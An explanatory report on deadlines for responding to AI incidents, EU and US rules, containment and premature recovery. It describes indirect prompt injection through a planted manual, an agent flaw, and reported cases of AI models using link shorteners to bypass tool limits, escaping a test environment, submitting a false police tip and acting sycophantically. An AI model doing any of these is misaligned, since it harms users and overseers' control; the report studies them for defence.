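# Response deadlines for AI incidents and the risk of restoring systems too early

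## What a response deadline covers, and what premature recovery means

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or in which an attacker compromises it. Examples include a chatbot promising refunds its owner never offered and a driverless car striking a pedestrian. The system's operator then has to stop the harm, find out what went wrong, correct it and decide when to resume normal service. This work is called incident response. Laws, regulators and contracts often set a time limit, called a response deadline, for some part of it.

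Short deadlines limit the damage from a faulty system by making its operator act sooner. But an operator short of time may declare a fault fixed before knowing its cause or extent, switch the system back on, and see the same failure again. How serious that risk is depends a good deal on which part of the work the deadline covers.

### The stages of incident response

The usual account of the stages of incident response comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issued its first document on the subject in 1991, according to *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026). The current edition of its guide is Special Publication 800-61, Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It replaced a 2012 edition that arranged the stages in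 a circle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity.

Nelson and colleagues map those stages onto the six functions of NIST's broader Cybersecurity Framework. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response, while Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation. Lessons feed back into all six while the response is under way. They rewrote the guidance partly because recovery now often takes weeks or months, whereas organisations usually finished both response and recovery within a day or two when the 2012 edition came out.

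An invented case makes the stages concrete. An online furniture shop runs an AI assistant that answers customers' questions by looking things up in a library of manuals and policies. It can also pay refunds of up to $200 without asking anyone. One Friday an intruder gets into a supplier's account and uploads a sofa manual containing a hidden line of text, which instructs any AI system reading it to approve every refund. (Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.)

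An accountant detects the problem on Monday morning, when she notices that weekend refunds ran at six times the normal rate. Her colleagues rule out a sale and a bookkeeping error as causes, then declare an incident.

Containment means stopping the harm from continuing or spreading, whether or not anyone knows the cause. The shop stops the assistant from paying refunds but lets it keep answering questions about sofas. This takes an hour and is done before anyone knows about the manual.

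Eradication means removing the cause. After two days of reading the logs, the staff find the manual, delete it, remove its copies from the assistant's search index and lock the supplier's account. Nelson and colleagues define eradication loosely, as mitigating an incident's effects, but their examples mostly involve removing the cause: deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and dealing with every vulnerability the attacker exploited.

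Recovery returns the system to normal service. Nelson and colleagues want the operator to check a restored system for signs of compromise and fix the root causes of the incident before putting it back into production. A root cause is a condition that was necessary for the incident and can cause it again. Afterwards, the operator should monitor the system and declare the recovery over only when it meets set criteria. For example, the shop replays old refund requests through the assistant, gives it back a $20 limit, and watches it for a week before restoring the full $200.

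The last stage is review. The shop writes up what happened and decides that a person will read supplier uploads from now on.

In practice the stages overlap. In its guidance on AI incidents, Microsoft tells teams to stop ongoing harm first, but to start investigating before containment is finished. Teams may also have to return to containment if they discover something new during eradication, as the shop would if it found a second bad manual on Wednesday.

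### Four deadlines

A rule that an operator must "respond within 72 hours" could mean any of four things.

- A reporting deadline is the latest time at which the operator must tell an authority about the incident. If the assistant had also disclosed customers' addresses, the shop might owe a privacy regulator a report within days.
- A containment deadline is the latest time at which the operator must have stopped the harm, here by cutting off refunds.
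- A repair deadline is the latest time at which the operator must have patched, corrected or otherwise dealt with the fault, here the manual and the open door it came through.
- A restoration deadline is the latest time at which the service must be running again. The firm that supplies the assistant may have promised the shop, by contract, to end any outage within 48 hours.

An operator can meet one of these deadlines without making progress on the others. An operator that shuts a system down has met a containment deadline but may know nothing about the cause. A report filed on time may contain little beyond the fact that something happened. The restoration deadline is the most awkward of the four, because an operator can meet it by switching a faulty system back on. An operator can make a milder version of the same mistake by meeting a repair deadline with a patch that only hides the symptom.

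When the clock starts also matters. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure such as power and water, argues that the useful measure runs from the onset of the incident, or of the unsafe behaviour, to effective containment. That span includes detection, checking the alert, working out what it means, escalation, approval, the containment action and confirmation that the action worked. A clock that starts at discovery leaves out the time before it, which in the furniture shop was the whole weekend when the money went.

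A short containment deadline and a short restoration deadline have close to opposite effects on safety, because the consequences of delay change once containment succeeds. While the assistant is paying out false refunds, every hour adds to the loss, so there is a strong case for acting before anyone understands the problem. Once the refund power is off, the losses stop, and delay only means that customers wait for a human to handle their refunds. A hurried restart, however, may repeat the whole weekend's losses.

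Nelson and colleagues advise responders to balance quick recovery against the need for a more thorough investigation when choosing a strategy, and warn that every choice has trade-offs. They also suggest deciding in advance how long a containment measure should last. For example, responders might remove an emergency workaround within hours and a temporary one within two weeks. Restrictions like these are interim measures. They reduce the harm until a lasting repair is ready, so an operator can meet a tight containment deadline without rushing the repair.

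However, lost service can itself be a serious harm, as it would be for software that helps run a hospital or a power grid, and in those cases a restoration deadline also protects people. Containment can also be partial. If the shop had only lowered the refund limit to $50, both the harm and the loss of service would have continued in part, and neither restoring full service quickly nor waiting would have been clearly right.

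### Premature recovery

Premature recovery means returning a system to service while all or part of the cause of the incident is still present. *SCOPE-DT* (Roy, 2026) uses a similar term, "premature restoration", for giving an AI agent back its normal authority before the recorded time at which it was actually safe to do so. The agents in the paper act on factories, bank payments or insurance claims through a software model of the operation.

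Roy simulated 288 runs to compare ways of restricting and restoring such agents. Suspending every action never led to a premature restart, but normal work resumed 29 seconds late on average. Roy's own method, which restricts only the affected actions and attaches conditions to their return, restarted too early in 0.93% of cases, with an average delay of 4.2 seconds. Rechecking every policy restarted too early in 5.22% of cases despite a longer average delay of 7.4 seconds, so a slower method is not always safer. But Roy generated the restoration times from a recovery model specified for each method, so the figures illustrate a trade-off rather than measure one in the field. Real operators also lack the simulation's record of when a system was ready to restart, and usually learn that a recovery was premature only when the failure comes back.

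Premature recovery usually takes one of three forms.

**The operator never found the cause.** When a fault is intermittent, a period without errors looks the same as a repair. Suppose the shop restarts its assistant on Monday afternoon, with full powers, to see what happens. Refunds look normal because nobody that afternoon asks about the sofa whose manual contains the hidden line, so the staff conclude that the weekend's problem was a glitch.

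**The operator found the cause but removed only part of it.** For example, the staff delete the manual, but the search index still holds a copy, or the intruder still has the supplier's password. Finding a problem and removing it completely seem to be separate skills. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 language models as incident responders on ten simulated sets of compromised cloud machines. The models reliably found the problems that alerts pointed to, but struggled to investigate beyond the alerts and to complete the clean-up. The result does not carry over directly to human teams repairing AI systems, because the responders were AI agents and the machines were ordinary servers. However, a team that works from its alerts and stops work when the alerts stop could make the same error.

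**The damage had spread beyond the part that the operator repaired.** Over the weekend the assistant also wrote "free returns approved" into several hundred customer records, and the warehouse software acts on those notes. Even after the shop cleans its document library perfectly, the notes continue to cause losses. Nelson and colleagues call judging the size of an incident one of the hardest parts of the work, and warn that a superficial search can let the incident continue indefinitely on other targets without the organisation's knowledge.

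A recurrence is the return of the same failure or the same intruder after the operator has declared the incident over. It is good evidence of premature recovery, but premature recovery doesn't always lead to a recurrence. The intruder with the supplier's password may lose interest and never return, even though the shop recovered too early. Counts of recurrences will therefore tend to understate how often operators restart too soon.

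A later failure with a different cause is a new incident. If a pricing error in March leads the assistant to sell wardrobes for a dollar, that does not make January's recovery premature. It is harder to classify a failure caused by a hidden line that somebody else planted in another supplier's manual. This is a new incident if the root cause in January was one bad manual, but a recurrence if the root cause was that the assistant acts on instructions it finds in documents. The broader description fits the definition better, since deleting one manual left in place a condition that could produce the incident again. Operators have some reason to prefer the narrower description, because it makes their record look better.

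### Why AI systems strain the stages

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) argues that NIST's stages remain valid for AI systems but that the measures within each stage must change. An AI system's outputs vary with its training data and the information it looks up, which makes root causes hard to identify. There may be no faulty line of code to correct. Removing the cause can mean retraining the model without some of its training data, or reverting to an earlier version.

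The institute describes three imagined incidents, each with a version in which the companies are badly prepared and never find the cause. In one, a company retrains another firm's model for a client, using mislabelled data from several sources. The client's production plans go wrong, neither supplier has kept logs of the retraining, and the client ends the contract. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, says in its slides that AI systems are so complicated that finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, so an operator needs a plan, written before deployment, for what to do with the system in the meantime. A repair deadline of a few days would often pass before the operator had found the cause.

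Agents add a further difficulty because they act on other systems. An agent stopped halfway through a bank transfer may have sent the money, failed to send it, or completed only part of the transfer, and repairing the agent does not show which of these happened. Roy says the operator must establish the outcome of each uncertain action, and compensate for partial ones where policy requires it, before the agent resumes normal work. Shared models are another difficulty. Thapa and colleagues point out that a single compromise at a model's source can reach all the operators who rely on it at once, though they concede that empirical evidence of failures spreading this way is sparse.

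Poor visibility can also lead to the opposite mistake. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns in the full edition of its guide that operators who cannot see how far an incident reaches may shut down much more than they need to.

Researchers and standards bodies describe the field as unsettled. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what AI security needs most. Incident response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness but were not among the ten most important items. They describe current practice as "fragmented and sometimes improvised". Established procedures suit data leaks fairly well, but mostly do not suit model theft, model tampering, manipulated inputs or misalignment (a system pursuing aims its developers did not intend), which lack clear methods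 of detection or repair. Thapa and colleagues likewise call AI-specific playbooks "nascent".

Frameworks for responding to AI incidents are being proposed. *Defending AI Systems*, from the industry coalition CoSAI, adapts the NIST stages and adds AI-specific records to keep, such as logs of prompts and of the tools an agent used. *AIR* (2026) builds containment, recovery and eradication into how an agent runs, and claims to be the first incident response framework for agents based on language models. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon of NIST were still "sketching the problem space" in *AI Incident Management*.

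Nobody has yet assembled a record of which responses work. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents and classified the responses that news articles described, from new restrictions and lawsuits to outright denial. They did not check whether the organisation involved ever carried out a response, or whether the response reduced harm or prevented a recurrence.

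## Which deadlines apply after an AI incident

Suppose the furniture shop trades in the EU, and its assistant also disclosed customers' addresses over that weekend. Two deadlines now apply. Privacy law normally gives the shop 72 hours from learning of the leak to tell the data protection authority, and the assistant's supplier has promised by contract to end any outage within 48 hours. AI law sets no third deadline, because it does not require incident reports about assistants that discuss furniture and pay small refunds. It could require a report if the shop used a similar system to sort job applications.

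Whether a deadline applies to a company depends first on its role. The EU's AI Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must file most of the reports, even though the deployer is often the first to see the harm. Whether a deadline applies also depends on how the system is used, where the company sells it, and what harm occurred, since many rules allow less time after a death than after property damage.

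The table below gives the main rules as of early December 2026. It uses three legal categories. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education or law enforcement, and those used as safety components in regulated products. General-purpose models are the large models on which companies build many different systems. Under US state law, frontier developers are companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

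| Rule | Who is bound | What starts the clock | Time allowed | What must be done by then | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (reports) | Providers of high-risk systems | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the widest harms | Report, which may be incomplete at first | Formally since 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until 2 December 2027 |
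| AI Act, Article 73 (authorities) | Market surveillance authorities | The authority receives the report | 7 days | Take appropriate measures | As above |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Providers of high-risk systems | The provider has reason to think the system breaks the Act | "Immediately" | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system | No; from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 79 | Operators of risky systems that break the Act | The authority orders action | A period the authority sets, up to 15 working days or a shorter limit in product law | Correct, withdraw or recall the system | Since 2 August 2026, though the high-risk rules come later |
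| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | The company becomes aware of the incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | First report | Yes, as a voluntary commitment |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | The maker becomes aware of an exploited flaw or severe security incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Early warning, then a fuller report | Since 11 September 2026 |
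| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Report | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | The developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours | Report | No; from 1 January 2027 |
| US vehicle-defect rules | Vehicle and equipment manufacturers | The manufacturer determines that a safety defect exists | 5 working days | Report the defect | Yes |
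| US vehicle-recall law | Vehicle manufacturers that choose to repair | The owner brings the vehicle in | 60 days, as a presumption | Repair adequately | Yes |

### Reports under the EU AI Act

Article 73, which Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces in full, covers "serious incidents". These are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) in the country where the incident happened.

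The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. A provider therefore cannot gain time by leaving its investigation unfinished. After a death the limit is 10 days, and suspicion of a link is enough to trigger the duty. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means unlawful conduct that harms consumers in several EU countries.

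These limits would be hard to meet if the report had to explain the cause. It doesn't, because the provider may send an incomplete first report and complete it later. The provider must then investigate "without delay", assess the risk and take corrective action, but Article 73 sets no number of days for any of this. (It also bars the provider from altering the system in ways that could spoil the evidence before telling the authorities.)

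The authority also has a deadline, and must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. For a product that poses a serious risk, these can include withdrawal or recall. The authority may therefore have to decide whether to restrict a system with only the incomplete first report. That favours restrictions it can lift later, since a week is little time to judge a repair.

Under Article 73, some providers have to report only infringements of fundamental rights, because another law already covers them. These are providers of AI in medical devices and providers of certain systems who have equivalent reporting duties elsewhere. The article doesn't apply to driverless cars, because the AI Act leaves vehicles mostly to their own safety legislation.

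The European Commission should have issued guidance on these rules by 2 August 2025, but it opened a consultation on a draft only on 26 September 2025. By late July 2026 it had still not published a final version, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Under the draft, if nobody knows exactly where an incident happened, the provider can use the deployer's business location to choose which authority to report to, as the law firm Freshfields explains. That authority may be hard to find. The Future of Privacy Forum lists only five countries that had formally notified the Commission of their contact points, with three more awaiting final national decisions.

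### Whether Article 73 binds anyone yet

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the start date as 2 August 2026. The Act's timetable supports this, at least on its face. In the amended text, which appears in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, every provision without a date of its own applies from that day, and Article 73 has no date of its own.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone Article 73.

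However, the postponed sections include the test for whether a system is high-risk. Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so for now it seems to apply to nobody. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new start date only if their designs change significantly from that date onward. The maker of a recruitment tool on sale today would therefore not have to file Article 73 reports now, and might not have to in 2028 if the tool's design doesn't change significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate date, 2 August 2030.

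This interpretation of how the provisions fit together could differ from the final guidance. Until that guidance is published, a provider that treats the 2-, 10- and 15-day deadlines as binding risks little more than unnecessary paperwork.

The Omnibus also changed where some reports go, but not their time limits. When the same company or corporate group develops both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the provider generally reports to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The same applies to high-risk AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine.

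### Orders to correct a system

Article 20 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to act immediately if it has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act. The provider can correct the system, withdraw it from the market, disable it or recall it. Since disabling the system is enough, Article 20 works more like a containment deadline than a repair deadline. It does not yet apply because it is in the postponed part of the Act.

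Article 79 comes closer to setting a fixed repair deadline. An authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority may set the period, but it cannot exceed "the shorter of 15 working days" and any period set by the relevant product law, according to the European Commission's *Article 79*.

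The 15-day limit probably applies to all corrective action, although its position straight after "recall it" could suggest that it covers only recalls. Under a later paragraph, the authority must step in if the operator fails to take "adequate corrective action" within the period. The text also doesn't specify when the 15 days begin. The natural starting point is when the operator receives the order, since it can hardly comply before then.

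In-Q-Tel warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, so some operators may reach the limit of fifteen working days, or about three weeks, without an answer. However, the authority's evaluation comes first and has no fixed length, so an operator that starts investigating straight after the incident may have much longer. An operator that still has no answer can comply with the order by withdrawing the system, without claiming to have repaired it. Withdrawal costs money, though, and an operator could be tempted to present a partial fix as a complete one. The order would then give protection only if the authority could tell that the fix was incomplete.

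Article 79, unlike Article 73, already applies to some AI systems. According to a recital on Springlex, its procedure also covers risky systems that breach the Act's prohibitions or transparency requirements, and most of those rules are now in force. An authority could use the procedure today against a dangerous chatbot that hides from users that it is a machine.

The 15-day limit is also unusual within the Act. When a high-risk system complies with the Act but is still dangerous, the authority can set a period with no stated maximum, according to the European Commission's *Article 82*. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can order a company it supervises to comply within "a reasonable period", and can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover if the company fails to do so. These penalties give the company a strong reason to declare the work finished. But it must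 tell the AI Office what it has done, and supplying misleading information in answer to a request carries a separate fine.

### General-purpose models and software products

Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the EU AI Act describes as posing "systemic risk", have had to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to the law firm network act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Because the measures need only be "possible", a company that is still investigating can describe the repairs it is considering without promising that any of them works.

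The deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. Signatories promise a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the example given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). They have 10 days for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

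While an incident remains unresolved, signatories update the AI Office at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The code sets no deadline for resolving the incident, so a company with a difficult fault can keep investigating as long as it keeps reporting.

In an early case in July 2026, models undergoing an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test broke out of it and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, considers that incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. The Act's definition partly supports this concern because it is based on harm that has already happened. A model that escapes without causing damage could fall outside the definition, even if the next escape would be worse.

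A regulator can ask for more information after a company's first report. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on their recent incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response.

The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law on the security of software and connected devices. It covers any AI system that a company sells as such a product, whether or not the system is high-risk. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification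 within 72 hours.

The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or other mitigating measure becomes available. As in the code of practice, this deadline depends on when the repair is ready. The final report on a severe incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification, whether or not the manufacturer has finished the repair by then.

### The United States

California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The term "critical safety incident" covers only four kinds of event: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads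 to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape oversight in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. This gives the developer time to rule out false alarms, but also some control over when the period starts.

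Under vehicle law, too, a manufacturer has five working days to report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) after determining that the defect exists. The investigation leading to that determination has no fixed length. The rule covers driving software as well as brakes. A separate NHTSA order, in the version that took effect in June 2025, gave companies five days to report the more serious crashes involving driverless cars, whether or not anyone had identified a defect.

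After a recall, the manufacturer must offer a free remedy. If it chooses to repair a vehicle and does not do so adequately within 60 days of the owner bringing it in, the law presumes that it took too long. This deadline suits private cars better than robotaxis, because a company that runs its own driverless fleet has no outside owner to bring a car in and start the 60 days.

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals in Congress were still pending in early December 2026, so none of them adds a binding deadline.

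### Few dates for repair, none for restoration

None of the table's ten rows requires anyone to switch a system back on. Six require a report, a seventh requires an authority to act, and the other three concern correction or repair. One of those three deadlines is given only as "immediately", another starts with an authority's order, and the last starts when a car owner visits a garage.

AI rules usually set a deadline for reporting an incident. They often require repairs too, but tend to use phrases like "without delay" instead of dates. This difference makes sense because a company can report what it knows on the tenth day and add the rest later, but nobody can say in advance how long it will take to find an unknown fault.

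Firmer dates exist elsewhere. A US federal directive sets dates for government agencies to patch software, India gave X a few days to act on its chatbot Grok, and regulators in finance and health care have written deadlines for restoring services. For most AI systems, though, a restoration deadline is more likely to come from a contract than a statute.

### One incident, many clocks

An invented case shows how the deadlines overlap. A frontier developer with offices in California and New York has signed the EU code of practice. In January 2028 it starts selling a program that ranks emergency calls by urgency, a high-risk use under the AI Act. The program runs on dispatchers' computers and relies on the developer's general-purpose model. The developer's contract with one European emergency service requires it to end any outage within 48 hours.

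In March an intruder breaks into the developer's network and alters the model's weights. The program ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint, and the caller dies. The developer learns of both the death and the altered weights at 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March. If the rules have not changed by then, its calendar looks like this:

- **Monday 6 March:** Article 20 requires immediate action. The developer disables the program, and dispatchers rank calls by hand.
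- **Tuesday 7 March, 9 a.m.:** The early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act is due. So is California's 24-hour notice, if the altered model is still running somewhere and endangering lives.
- **Wednesday 8 March, 9 a.m.:** The contract requires the program to be working again.
- **Thursday 9 March, 9 a.m.:** The fuller Cyber Resilience Act notification and the New York report are due.
- **Saturday 11 March:** The code of practice's five days for a serious cybersecurity breach run out.
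- **Thursday 16 March:** The 10-day limits for a death run out under both Article 73 and the code. The developer already suspects its model, so Article 73 in fact requires it to report at once.
- **Tuesday 21 March:** California's ordinary 15 days run out.
- **Sunday 9 April:** The final Cyber Resilience Act report is due, if the developer sent the fuller notification on 9 March.

The Article 73 report goes to the AI Office, because the developer built both the model and the program. The AI Office then has seven days to take measures, and may later order a correction within a period it considers reasonable. If the program had run on another company's model, a national authority would have handled the case, and the 15-working-day limit would have applied. The deadline for an order issued on Monday 20 March would then have been Monday 10 April.

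The developer can use a single document for much of this work, since the early reports require similar facts and allow later corrections. The difficult deadline is Wednesday morning, because by then the developer may not know how the intruder got in or whether the copy of the model it plans to reinstall is clean. The contract requires it to restart the program that day, though no statute in the table does. The emergency service had good reason to ask for that promise, because ranking calls by hand is slower and callers may be harmed while they wait.

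## Stopping the harm quickly while keeping the evidence

When the developer disabled the emergency-call program on that Monday in March, the wrong rankings stopped, but dispatchers lost the correct ones too. Operators often have milder options. Their choice also affects the investigation, because some ways of stopping an AI system erase the record of what it did.

### Five ways to contain an AI system

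The times in this table are rough, and they assume that the operator prepared the measure before the incident.

| Measure | How fast it acts | What it leaves in place | Evidence it can destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the system off | Seconds to minutes | The cause, and any effects that have already reached other systems | Anything held only in working memory, such as open conversations and half-finished tasks |
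| Roll back to an earlier version | Minutes to about a day | Causes outside the replaced version, such as a planted document or a stolen password | The faulty version and its settings, if the older copy overwrites them |
| Disable one feature or tool | Minutes | The model's behaviour, and other routes to the same harm | Little, except the record of what the system had permission to do |
| Restrict who may use it | Minutes | The fault itself, for everyone who still has access | Account histories, if staff delete accounts instead of suspending them |
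| Add a filter | Minutes for a simple rule, days or more for a trained one | The cause, and any harmful action the filter misses | Blocked requests, if the filter discards them without logging them |

Thapa and colleagues describe a way of preparing that they call "bounded deployment". The AI system runs with narrow permissions and isolated from other systems, the operator can return to an earlier version, and a person approves certain actions. An operator with none of these measures may have no quick option except to switch everything off.

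Narrow measures keep more of the service running, but an operator can easily make them too narrow. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* describes a flaw in Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to an AI agent on a computer. A malicious browser extension could use Dispatch to run code on that computer. Claude's developer, Anthropic, is retiring the feature, but Weizman argues that other Claude features share the design that made the attack possible.

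Agents can also find their own way around a restriction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. An operator that disables one tool therefore needs to ask what else the agent could use to do the same thing.

A filter can use a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, instead of a list of banned words. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that checks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The alert matters as much as the block because a filter that works silently can hide the model's repeated attempts.

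### What to save first

Investigators of computer break-ins normally collect the most perishable evidence first. For an AI system, that suggests roughly this order:

- The agent's memory, meaning the notes it keeps between tasks, and any task still in progress. New conversations can overwrite the notes, and a shutdown can wipe out the task.
- Logs of prompts, outputs and tool use. Many systems delete these after a set period. The outputs need saving as well as the prompts, because a model may answer the same question differently the second time.
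- The documents that the system looked up, and its search index. If the furniture shop's staff delete the sofa manual before copying it, they lose the best evidence they have.
- Tool permissions, before anyone changes them. Otherwise nobody can later establish whether the assistant really could pay $200 without approval.
- The system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation) and other settings. Somebody will probably edit these within the first hour.
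- The exact version of the model. A company that rents its model cannot copy it, but can write down the version's name and ask the supplier to keep it available.

With the right tools, copying all this may take minutes. Without them it could take a day, which is too long if the system is hurting people. The operator can often avoid the choice by cutting the system off from its users and tools while leaving the machine running. That stops the harm and preserves the working memory. (US agencies face a similar question of order when they patch software, because a patch can remove signs of an earlier break-in.)

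Old logs can be valuable long after an incident. Anthropic searched 481 million stored transcripts and found four incidents in which models had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them real access.

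Anthropic has also agreed to give METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR can use them to check whether the same behaviour occurred earlier without anyone noticing. An operator that saves only the logs from the day of the failure cannot make that check.

### Acting before anyone knows the cause

Engineers who run large websites usually limit the harm first and diagnose the cause afterwards. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a handbook that Google engineers published in 2016, tells staff to resist the urge to look for the root cause during a major outage. They should first get the service working as well as it can, for example by diverting traffic or turning off a failing part, while saving logs for the later diagnosis.

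Undoing the latest change often ends an outage, even if the engineer doesn't understand the outage, because recent changes cause most outages (roughly 70%, according to the handbook).

OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT in April 2025. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

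OpenAI spent two days watching early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it started a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

OpenAI took longer to understand the cause. In its first statement, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to the night of 29 April, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. The software developer Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin". Willison (2025) was much happier with the longer analysis of 2 May, and compared it to a good report on a website outage.

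According to that analysis, several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring ones. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the effect worse.

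If OpenAI had waited for this explanation before starting the rollback, users would have had the sycophantic model for four more days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Even on 2 May, the company called its findings an "early assessment". Its existing tests would not have produced an answer sooner, because the automated evaluations and a small user trial had both looked good. Only some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off.

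A rollback suited this case because the fault arrived with an update and OpenAI still had an earlier version that it considered acceptable. A rollback would not have helped the furniture shop, because the assistant's older version would have read the same sofa manual. A rollback also can't undo what has already happened, such as a decision somebody made on a flattering chatbot's advice.

### What a slow response costs

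On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. The model filled in the form as though it were a witness, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic*, 2026). The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

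Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the false homicide tip in its logs on 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police also said the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded, so it did little damage. If it had reached detectives, they could have spent weeks on a false lead before anyone warned them.

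The call to the police came 81 days after the tip, and Anthropic noticed nothing for the first 72 of those days. A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the total only to 75 days. No such rule seems to have applied, since a false tip is not one of the four kinds of incident that California's SB 53 covers.

The order of Anthropic's search may explain part of the delay. Its review of transcripts began in July with cybersecurity tests, then widened to other tests with possible internet access (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). The company looked for severe incidents first, then milder ones. That is a sensible way to search a huge archive, but it put the police near the end of the order.

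The review also found that Claude had run commands on a server through a software flaw and reached data that normally required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases "minimal", but it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations before the review was finished.

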